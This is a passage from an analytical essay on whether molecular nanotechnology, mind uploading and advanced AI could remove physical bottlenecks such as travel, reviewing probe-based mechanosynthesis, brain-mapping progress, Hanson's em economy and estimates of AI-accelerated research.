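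This method is probably the closest to commercial use, which would be in quantum computers. It doesn't lead directly to Drexler's factory, because the needle only removes atoms. The new atoms have to come from a gas, and few gases supply them reliably.

### Forcing a reaction with a probe

CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company, has begun to press reactive molecules into place, as Drexler's factory would. Its authors include Freitas and Merkle.

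The end of an ordinary microscope needle has an unknown arrangement of atoms, which makes its chemistry unpredictable. The company in effect inverted the instrument by building the product on the probe, a silicon pyramid with a clean, flat top. Tall, three-legged molecules stand below it on a second piece of silicon. Each can both image the flat top and serve as a tool. The operators strip an iodine atom from the molecule's head, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms, then set the voltage to zero and push the surfaces together until a bond forms.

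Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon and put a pair of carbon atoms in their place, which worked in 184 of 197 attempts. Their largest pattern is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also attached a second pair to one they had already placed, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

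About one in 15 of 351 attempts at four kinds of step failed. At that rate, a nine-step pattern comes out right the first time a little over half the time, and a hundred-step pattern about once in a thousand tries. Drexler thought one error in 10^8 would be good enough for a simple early machine.

The same tool did much worse on bare silicon, where there is no hydrogen to limit the reaction. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They redesigned it for removing silicon, replacing one germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). This is impressive, but the true failure rate could still be almost 2 percent.

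These results support Drexler's reply to Smalley about sticky fingers, since changing the tool changed what stuck to it. They also show how much this work depends on experiment, because theory could not predict with confidence which bond would break when the carbon tool pulls away. The company calculated that the two candidates are almost equally strong.

Each tool works once, and the operators then move to a fresh molecule. The papers do not give the time per step. All the authors work or have worked for the company, which has filed patents and keeps its raw data private, so confirmation by another laboratory would be valuable.

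### DNA and molecular motors

In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of viral DNA into chosen shapes about 100 nanometres across by adding more than 200 short strands, each of which binds particular parts of the long one together. The method, called DNA origami, needs no probe because the strands bind in the right places as they drift in warm salt water, and billions of copies form at once. In 2017 a group in Munich made visible amounts of a DNA rod in a bioreactor of a few litres.

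Precision is lower in DNA structures. Another Munich group checked individual strands in 2018 and found that the share in the right place ranged from 48 percent at the edges to 95 percent in the middle. Also in 2018, researchers used electric fields to swing a DNA machine's 25-nanometre arm between chosen positions in milliseconds. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an unsigned digest, lists newer work on folding DNA faster and with higher yields, and software for planning structures about a thousandth of a millimetre wide.

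Synthetic motors are smaller still. Ben Feringa built the first light-driven rotary motor in 1999 and shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Getting such molecules to do useful work has been harder. *When will artificial molecular machines start working for us?* (2011) describes synthetic switches as plentiful and true machines as rare. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring that travels along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. It takes about 12 hours per amino acid, almost 900,000 times as long as a ribosome. According to Brevix, another laboratory used a motor in late 2025 to direct the synthesis of a rotaxane, a ring threaded on an axle.

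### How long one gram would take

The best recent figure for placing molecules with a probe comes from Oak Ridge, which placed 37 in 25 hours. At that rate, placing a gram of carbon monoxide would take about 1.7 billion billion years.

Removing hydrogen is much faster, at 100 atoms a second. Even if a probe could place carbon atoms at that rate, assembling a gram of carbon, about 5 × 10^22 atoms, would take 16 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Drexler's arm, at a million atoms a second, would still need more than a billion years, so his factory relies on huge numbers of arms.

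Today's probes would therefore have to become 10,000 times faster, but the shortage of machines is a far bigger problem. Every probe in these experiments is part of a large instrument that people built in a workshop, and nobody has used such a probe to make even one working arm.

Chemists can already make molecular structures and machines in huge numbers in a flask. A gram of DNA origami contains about 130 million billion copies. Leigh's group ran about a billion billion of its slow machines at once and got milligrams of product, or more than 20 trillion amino acids a second in total. But chemists had to put the amino acids on every track in the right order beforehand. DNA and short protein chains are also soft materials, which are useful for medicine and sensors but can't replace a car or a chair.

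### The forecast for 2025

In 2005 Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, says the first comprehensive description of an experimental path to a working nanofactory appeared in 2025. Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026) still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones considers three explanations for the slow progress. The political one, popular with supporters of the work, is that a conservative scientific establishment blocked it and took the money for ordinary materials science. Jones doubts this, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career and American quarrels did not constrain anyone in China. The practical explanation is that Drexler and his followers underestimated the difficulties.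 The conceptual one is that they took the wrong lessons from biology.

Jones had set out the practical difficulties in 2005, in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*:

1. Surfaces rearrange themselves. Designers assume that atoms stay where a model puts them, but some small diamond clusters, for example, turn out to have a coat of graphite-like carbon.
2. Heat makes parts wobble. Even diamond may not be stiff enough, especially since the mountings wobble too.
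3. Friction may produce too much heat. Where Jones could compare the estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low.
4. The machines need a motor, and Drexler had given only the outline of one.
5. Raw materials must get in while stray molecules stay out. That takes a valve that admits one kind of molecule and stops practically all water and oxygen.
6. Nobody had a convincing route from existing tools to the first factory. Freitas wanted to develop probe chemistry directly. Drexler preferred to start with soft, protein-like machines in water and later switch to hard, dry ones, which Jones could not imagine working.

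Twenty years later, Jones saw little progress on any of them. The Ottawa experiments have since made real progress on Freitas's route, but they also confirm Jones's concern about surfaces. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind moved and formed a new bond, even at 4 kelvin. The results on wobble are more encouraging for Drexler. The silicon tool worked 100 times out of 100 at 77 kelvin, where thermal vibration is about half as large as at room temperature because it grows roughly with the square root of absolute temperature. The experiments did not test friction, motors or valves, because they contain no molecular machinery with moving parts.

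Inside a cell, water molecules constantly jostle everything, surfaces attract each other strongly, and water is so thick at that scale that a moving part stops almost as soon as the push ends. Cells exploit these conditions by using parts that find each other through random motion and work by changing shape. Jones thinks engineers should copy such designs instead of shrinking gears and bearings, and progress in DNA origami and synthetic motors is good evidence for this view.

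But a sealed factory would contain no water, so part of the argument applies only to devices that work in the body. The wobble and the strong attraction between surfaces would remain in a vacuum, and both are already on Jones's practical list. The conceptual argument therefore explains why soft machines came first better than it shows that hard ones cannot work.

Maintaining a vacuum also costs money. In a 2008 exchange on Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)*, Jones argued that machines confined to a vacuum and low temperatures would have almost no economic importance. The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov replied that a factory turning out solar cells and more factories could pay for its own liquid helium. Jones answered that some industrial processes already use extreme vacuum or liquid helium, and that both are very expensive. Anissimov is right if the factory is productive enough,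 but nobody has tested the output figures his argument depends on.

### Whether anyone tried

Drexler gave his version of the political explanation in a 2004 paper, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*. He argued that researchers in many fields adopted the word "nanotechnology" to attract money, and that the leaders of this coalition then tried to exclude the original goal of building with atom-by-atom control. If he is right, the absence of a factory that builds this way is weak evidence that the idea can't work, because hardly anyone was funded to test it.

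Supporters made the same point under Jones's list of challenges, and one wrote that answering them properly would take millions of dollars. Jones replied that there was no conspiracy, and that few scientists applied for grants because few thought the idea had a chance. He would have turned down a $50 million programme but offered $2 million for preliminary studies.

Both accounts can be true, since the lack of results keeps scientists from applying, which in turn prevents results. A funder willing to pay before there is evidence breaks this cycle, and the Ottawa company eventually found one. The chemist Damian Allis, whose biography appears in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, joined the company's predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought that firm in 2017, and the Canadian government has also contributed. Nearly 60 people signed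 the June 2026 paper.

This supports Drexler's side, because a dedicated team achieved reactions that Jones had considered formidably difficult. It also shows how slow such work can be. Allis joined the company 17 years before it reported removing a hydrogen atom by mechanical force, and its largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms.

### What a missed date shows

Kurzweil's timetable for nanotechnology was wrong by a large margin. One participant in the discussion under Jones's list had already called a 15-year timetable "simply not credible".

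The missed date should reduce confidence in the technology itself far more for people who believed the schedule than for people who always thought the work would take a century. Someone in 2005 might have given even odds that Drexler's factory was possible at all. If they trusted Kurzweil's schedule enough to give a possible factory an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2025, its absence should reduce their 50 percent to about 17 percent. If they had given it a 5 percent chance of arriving by then, they should now be at about 49 percent.

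AI is now clearly ahead of nanotechnology. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to come first, and More thought rapid physical change would require that order. The irrelevance argument therefore depends on AI developing the missing nanotechnology.

### What AI has contributed so far

AI has helped most with proteins. Drexler had turned toward stiffer parts because it was hard to predict how proteins fold, a difficulty AI has now largely removed. In 2025 David Baker's group in Seattle reported AI-designed enzymes that split a type of chemical bond in several steps and have shapes unlike those of natural enzymes that do the same job. In 2022 researchers at the same institute designed protein axles and rotors that fit together, but nothing drove them to turn in one direction. According to Brevix, the institute's newest company will sell small proteins that bind to receptors on cells, for use in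 medicine.

Better protein design makes it easier to start on Drexler's preferred route from soft machines to hard ones. But it has not yet produced a machine that can follow instructions to build a range of other things, and the switch from water to vacuum looks as hard as it did in 2005.

AI has mainly saved labour in work with probes. *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces* (2024) describes software that learned to strip bromine from hundreds of molecules on gold without constant supervision. At Oak Ridge, the software can run overnight, but each move still takes a minute and the probe tip still wears out.

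Jones doubts that AI will rescue the programme if it rests on a mistaken idea of how small machines should work. He may be too pessimistic if the main difficulty is finding the right tools. By making small changes to one molecule, the Ottawa team went from succeeding about half the time to 163 successes in a row. Software that could predict such changes would help chemists avoid many failed designs, though they would still have to make each new tool and test it under the microscope.

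## What brain research shows about replacing travel with mind uploading

A machine that assembled shoes at home would save a delivery, but its owner would still have to drive to work. For passengers, the argument that slow progress in transport doesn't matter relies on whole brain emulation, which would turn a person into a file that could cross an ocean by cable. Nobody has emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. But the brain maps that an emulation would start from have improved enormously.

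### From tissue to a running model

The field's usual plan is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. The participants included Hanson, Freitas and Merkle.

Chemicals first preserve the brain. A machine cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and microscopes photograph each slice. Software then follows every nerve fibre from one picture to the next and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers have to add what the pictures do not show directly, such as how strongly each synapse acts and when each type of neuron fires. A computer then runs the model, updating every neuron many times a second, and links it to a simulated body and surroundings.

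Slicing destroys the brain, so with present methods a traveler would have to die before being uploaded. Kurzweil hopes to avoid this with microscopic robots that scan the brain from inside, but they depend on nanotechnology that had still not been developed by 2025.

An emulation has to work for the same internal reasons as the original, while a simulation only has to give similar results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A model that behaved like a typical human would be a major scientific achievement, but replacing a passenger's trip would require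 what Sandberg and Bostrom call an "individual brain emulation", which keeps most of one person's memories and skills.

Engineers would not need to understand how the brain thinks to emulate it, but they would need to know how its small parts behave. The main uncertainty in the plan is how small those parts must be. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale the details stop mattering. Computers have such a scale, since a programmer can ignore individual electrons, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains also lack one.

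The table gives its estimates for modelling a human brain at different levels of detail. The dates are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to run the model at normal speed. The earlier date in each pair is extrapolated from supercomputer prices and the later one from the prices of ordinary computers.

| What the model keeps track of | Memory, petabytes | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
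|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 0.05 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| Each neuron's spikes and each synapse | 8 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 1,000 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10,000 | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| Every single molecule | 310 billion | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

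In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spikes and small molecules. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that early emulations might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes. Simulating small molecules takes ten million times as much processing power as simulating spikes. The dates span only a few decades because Sandberg and Bostrom assume that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. The dates also don't account for when anyone will have a brain scan to run.

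### Forty years with the worm

In 1986, researchers in Cambridge published the first map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. They had spent 15 years tracing fibres by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or roughly $5 million for the whole worm.

If a connectome were enough, someone should have emulated the worm long ago, but no model comes near reproducing the full range of its behavior. OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, has simulated a worm that can crawl. A newer model called BAAIWorm also senses its surroundings and reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. A real worm also learns which smells go with food, sleeps, and leaves a feeding ground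 to search for a better one.

One experiment helps explain why. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring map does not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, which are one class of these chemicals.

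Progress has also been slow partly because few people work on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers first used light to activate chosen neurons in the worm in 2005, and nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of its neurons at once. So the worm is good evidence that a map alone isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that a map combined with recordings would fail.

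### A fly in a video

In September 2026, a consortium published the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). AI traced most of the fibres, but people had to check the result. The human labour totalled 44 person-years, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

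An earlier map of a female fly's brain had already led to a surprisingly successful model. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that Philip Shiu and colleagues gave all of the roughly 140,000 neurons identical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they adjusted by trial and error. This crude model still reproduced parts of how a fly reacts to sugar on its tongue and dust on its antennae. Because the researchers had so little room to fit the model, its success must come mostly from the wiring.

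Shiu's company, Eon Systems, then gave the model a virtual body. In a video from March 2026, the virtual fly follows a taste trail to some banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. Reports spread that the company had "uploaded" a fly, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a much more modest claim. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those few signals into steps. The team set the strength of many of these links by hand. It calls the visual input "decorative" because that input hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

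Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington replied by building a "digital sphinx", a model of a worm's nervous system connected to a virtual fly body. They trained a network to translate between the two, and the worm model made the fly walk. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, another neuroscientist, Srinivas Turaga, suspects that any random network could do the same. Shiu largely agreed, saying that the Eon fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

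The sphinx shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain, since the trained controllers can produce it almost entirely on their own. It does not undermine Shiu's earlier results on feeding and grooming, which did not rely on trained controllers. A fair test would be to replace the fly's connectome with a scrambled one and see which behaviours remain.

Soon after the male fly map came out, hobbyists made demonstrations of simulated fly brains playing video games. Mineault looked at the code behind several of them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The developer of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, admitted that the simulated fly had learned only one song and barely used its eyes.

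Even a perfect emulation of a fly's brain would leave a gap in the evidence for uploading people. Mineault notes that wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and determines a good deal of what flies do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does comes from learning. A passenger wants to arrive with their own memories, so the parts of the brain that differ between individuals matter most to them, and emulating a fly tests those parts least.

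### Fish, mice and people

The larval zebrafish is the best vertebrate for this work because its brain is tiny and transparent. Researchers have filmed more than 70,000 of its neurons at once, but only about once a second, which is a hundred times too slow for the fastest cells. In one small region that controls the eyes, a simple model built from about 3,000 mapped neurons correctly predicted how different groups of cells in other fish respond to eye position. Januszewski and Jain's team has now released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of the same fish, the combination that worm modellers lacked.

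Mapping a zebrafish neuron costs about $100. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

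At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain with 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion, more than a quarter of annual American GDP. Both figures are probably too low for present methods, because a neuron in the mouse sample has about six times as many synapses as one in the fly. At the male fly's rate of 3,800 neurons per year of labour, checking a human brain would take over 22 million years of labour. The images alone would fill about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human.

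The price per neuron of mapping a connectome halved about every five years between the first worm and the zebrafish. At that rate, a human connectome would cost $1 million around 2150, but this projection relies on only two prices, forty years apart. New methods can cut costs much faster, as they did for reading a human genome, where the cost fell about a hundred-thousand-fold in 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI tools make at least ten times fewer of the important tracing errors, which brings the cost of checking down to about the cost of taking the pictures. Because checking has been the main obstacle, a forecast based on the old trend is likely to be too pessimistic.

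Recording a brain's activity may be harder than mapping its structure. Researchers can take years to image a dead brain under a microscope, but they can record from a living one only briefly and through a limited number of probes or lenses. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, around 1 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult. They plan to learn from small animals how structure determines activity, then infer a large brain's activity from its structure. Nobody knows whether rules learned from fish and flies will hold for people.

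Some researchers would rather model the brain without mapping its wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. If such a model predicted a brain's responses well, it could be very useful in medicine. But unless it also reproduced the causes of those responses, it would be closer to a record of a person than to the person.

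Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70 percent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connections and their strengths. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to create an emulation. The median date for the first worm emulation was about 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the Singularity. The median dates for a mouse and a human were about 2065 and 2125. Few neuroscientists work on emulation, though, and specialists often misjudge dates even in their own field.

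### How long the file takes to arrive

Quiggin described supporters of mind uploading as expecting to transmit people at the speed of light. A signal in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the technology worked, the first bit would get from London to Sydney in about a tenth of a second. The time until the last bit arrived would depend on the size of the file and the capacity of the link.

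A petabyte is a plausible low estimate for a person. The roadmap's figure of 8 petabytes for a spiking model assumes 10^15 synapses, and many later estimates are about a tenth of that. Over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second:

8 × 10^15 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

That is roughly how long the flight takes. Sending the full 8 petabytes would take a week. If the model also had to include small molecules, it would grow to an exabyte and take about two and a half years to send. Shipping the data by air on about 33,000 hard disks, weighing about 23 tonnes, would then be much quicker.

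A modern undersea cable carries a few thousand times as much data as the link in this example. At 2,000 times the capacity, it could move about 2,000 passengers a day if each required a petabyte, which is as many as four or five large airliners carry, but only two a day if each required an exabyte.

Someone who had been to Sydney before could save time by leaving a copy of the file there and sending only what had changed since. If 1 percent of a one-petabyte file had changed, the update would take 13 minutes. If the simpler models are enough, transmission is probably not a serious obstacle, although describing it as travel at "the speed of light" is misleading. If a faithful model needs detailed chemistry, sending the data could take longer than making the trip by steamship.

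### What has to be there already

An uploaded mind would need a computer to run it. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the speed at which chips exchange data now limit large brain models more than processing power does. By their estimate, a simple model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip has enough processing power for this model but only 0.288 terabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven chips. The roadmap's 8-petabyte model of a human brain would need about 28,000.

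At full load these chips draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, or 39 megawatts in all, excluding cooling. A brain runs on about 20 watts. The emulation would use as much energy in roughly ten minutes as the jet fuel burned to fly one passenger from London to Sydney. The entire electricity supply of the United States could run about 12,500 such emulations. These figures are pessimistic, since chips will improve, and a model that ran slower than real time could use cheaper memory. Emulating a person with 10^14 synapses would take only a tenth as many chips, but someone would still have to manufacture those 2,800 chips, ship and house them, and connect them to the grid before the passenger could arrive.

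Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body and convincing surroundings would take a few hundred trillion operations a second, well under a thousandth of what the spiking brain model needs. A simulated body would be enough for a meeting or a conversation with relatives, but an emulated plumber would need a robot, which would have to travel by road or already be at the destination. They also warn that newly started emulations may need time to learn to use an unfamiliar body.

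Once a capable robot is in Sydney, however, a living person in London could operate it over the same cable. The round-trip delay of about a fifth of a second would make catching a ball difficult but would be acceptable for most repairs. Uploading would be much more useful over longer distances. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, which rules out live conversation and real-time remote control, so a mind that could travel there as data would have an advantage. On Earth, video calls and remote-controlled robots could replace many of the same trips without the need to slice a brain.

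The passenger may also object that the person who wakes up in Sydney is someone else. Sandberg and Bostrom list as a separate criterion of success that the emulation must continue the original person, so that the original has reason to care about its future as their own. Measuring behaviour cannot settle whether it does. If identity requires the same living brain, the traveller dies in London and a stranger with their memories arrives. The traveller survives if identity requires only the right continuity of memory and character. This second view has a problem when a scan leaves the original unharmed, or when two computers run the same file, because two separate people cannot both be the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity is not what matters in survival, and that a good copy is about as good as ordinary survival. People who disagree will still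 travel by plane, however well the technology works.

### Hanson's economy of copies

An employer has less reason to care whether a copy is the same person, as long as it can do the job. The economist Robin Hanson built a detailed forecast on this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulated people, or "ems", arrive before any other kind of AI can replace human workers, and works out the consequences mostly with standard economics.

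Training a good lawyer takes decades, but copying one would take as long as copying a file. Hanson therefore expects firms to make copies until an em's wage falls close to the cost of running it. Most ems would descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Many would be short-lived copies that an em makes for a single task. A firm with a problem in Sydney could start a copy of its best engineer there and end or retire the copy afterwards. The copy would not have to come home and have its memories merged with the original's, which nobody knows how to do.

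In the growth models, this turns labour into something factories can make. That would end Baumol's cost disease in any service ems could provide, because ems would be as plentiful as the computers to run them. Law, accounting, design, programming, management and most teaching would become software, as would the services ems buy for themselves. An em's haircut would be a change to an image, its restaurant meal would need no kitchen, and its commute would take no time. For ems, the irrelevance argument holds for nearly everything on Quiggin's list.

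Hardware, energy, cooling and space would be scarce for uploaded minds, or ems. Hanson expects ems to live in a few very dense cities to limit communication delays, with pipes bringing in cold water and carrying away the heat. His typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a tenth of a second on the cable to Sydney would feel like 100 seconds, and a reply would take over three minutes. A colleague waiting 22 hours for a one-petabyte visitor would experience two and a half years. Location would therefore matter more to ems than it does to office workers today.

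Present hardware would use far too much electricity for this. At 39 megawatts and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, one em running at human speed would use about $24 million of electricity a year. The hardware would have to become about 240 times as efficient to cut that bill to $100,000, and running the em a thousand times faster would take about a thousand times the computing. Hanson knows that ems need much better computers and assumes that those computers will exist. His book carefully describes what would follow from cheap emulation but gives little reason to expect it soon.

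Hanson's assumption about the order of events looks doubtful. By late 2026, AI systems that aren't copied from anyone's brain write most of the code at the leading AI companies, while the best emulation of an animal is a fly whose eyes serve no function. Much of what he expected ems to do in offices may therefore happen without uploading. These AI systems could replace business trips by doing the work themselves, but they can't replace family visits.

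### Those who keep their bodies

Hanson expects most ordinary humans to lose their jobs because they could not compete with ems on wages. They would stop commuting because they had no work to travel to. Those who owned shares or land could become rich as the em economy grew, while those with neither would depend on charity, insurance or the state.

The other limits on services would ease unevenly. Legal advice and lessons would be almost free. A nurse or barber would need a robot body controlled by an em, so prices would depend on the cost of robots, which would probably fall as cheap engineers improved them. A haircut would still take time, because a barber who thinks a thousand times faster cannot safely move the scissors that much faster, and the customer still has to sit in the chair.

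Mind uploading might not empty the roads, since remote work in England has barely reduced the time people spend travelling. Cheap drivers who are uploaded minds, or ems, would also make it easy to send a car to run an errand or fetch a child, which could add traffic. Ems would compete with everyone else for electricity and building land. A law could reserve some of each for people with bodies, but this would slow the ems' growth.

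Whether the Singularity had arrived would then depend largely on who counts as a person. If a thousand people uploaded and their copies numbered ten billion, most minds on Earth would never sit in traffic again, and the average experience of travel would have changed radically. But the eight billion people who had not uploaded might still spend an hour a day on the road.

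## How fast machine intelligence could remove the bottlenecks

Supporters of the strongest current form of the irrelevance argument expect AI to become better at research than people are, then to invent and build whatever it takes to remove the physical limits. Their argument doesn't depend on molecular factories, which nobody has built, or on mind uploading, which nobody has done even with a mouse. AI might eventually build assemblers, but it could start with ordinary robots in very large numbers. Max More objected in 1998 that a fast mind still has to wait for experiments and other people. His objection applies to both the inventing and the building, and how much it matters depends on how long the waits are.

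### What a very clever researcher would wait for

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in this prospect. Even so, he rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days, and he lists five things that would hold it back:

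- The outside world has its own speed. Growing cells can take weeks, animal experiments take months and human ones take years. Often each experiment depends on the result of the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so chaotic that more intelligence barely helps to predict them.
- People set limits through laws, habits and fears. One of his examples is supersonic flight.
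- Physical laws set limits that nobody can change.

Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time. An AI might find a way to test in a dish what now requires a live animal, or help design a faster kind of clinical trial. He writes that intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", a gradual version of the irrelevance argument. He predicts that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

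Amodei's main evidence is that ingenuity has often been the scarce input. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. CRISPR uses part of a bacterial immune system that biologists have known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. CRISPR is a good example, but he chose it with hindsight. Biologists in the 1990s had many other curious findings, and they could learn which were useful only by testing them.

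Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader asked how anyone could be confident that a far more capable AI would find no way around these bottlenecks. Amodei had already answered in a footnote that AI will keep getting smarter, but that each increase in intelligence will speed up science less than the one before. He similarly told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that AI would spread through the economy much faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly.

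Suppose a project takes ten years, seven of them spent thinking and three waiting for experimental results. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in just over three years, and making it faster still would save less than a month. To finish in one year, it would have to avoid about two-thirds of the waiting, for example by running fewer experiments.

### Where AI has saved time so far

Calculation has replaced experiment most completely in determining protein shapes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million of them, far more than laboratories could have measured. But it learned from structures that researchers had spent decades measuring, so it also illustrates Amodei's point about data.

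The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues had worked for about a decade on how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In early 2025 Google tested an AI "co-scientist" on the same question, and within two days it proposed the explanation they had reached but not yet published. One of their earlier papers contained part of the answer, which made the task easier. The AI greatly shortened the search for an explanation, but it also proposed several other hypotheses, and only the team's experiments showed which one was right.

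A project from 2026 also automated the experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed recipes for making protein without living cells, and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 of them. Together they cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent. People did much less planning and pipetting, but the reactions took as long as before. This approach works well when an experiment is small and quick enough to run thousands of times in parallel.

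Drug trials are large and slow. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says finding a candidate took about 18 months, instead of the usual several years. Human testing had begun by early 2022, but *Nature Medicine* did not publish the results of the first trial in patients until June 2025. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The drug would still need a larger and longer trial to win approval.

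The 12 weeks were needed for biological reasons, but most of the other three years must have gone on safety checks, planning, recruitment, analysis and publication. People could shorten much of that if they chose to. During the pandemic, for example, American regulators waited almost a month after the results of a COVID vaccine trial before meeting to discuss whether to authorise the vaccine, partly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. AI has shortened drug design much more than drug testing, and a good part of the remaining delay depends on institutions.

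### A century of research in ten years

Two philosophers at the research group Forethought have tried to estimate the total effect on technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a standard equation for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β is set at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. With these values, making a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches that of human researchers, far more than required.

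So far this treats research as pure thought. To include experiments, they split research effort into thinking, C, and physical inputs such as laboratory work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If P stays fixed, speeding up progress tenfold at once requires 80 times as much thinking, compared with 22 times if thinking were the only input. An AI whose efforts grow ten-million-fold could still easily supply that.

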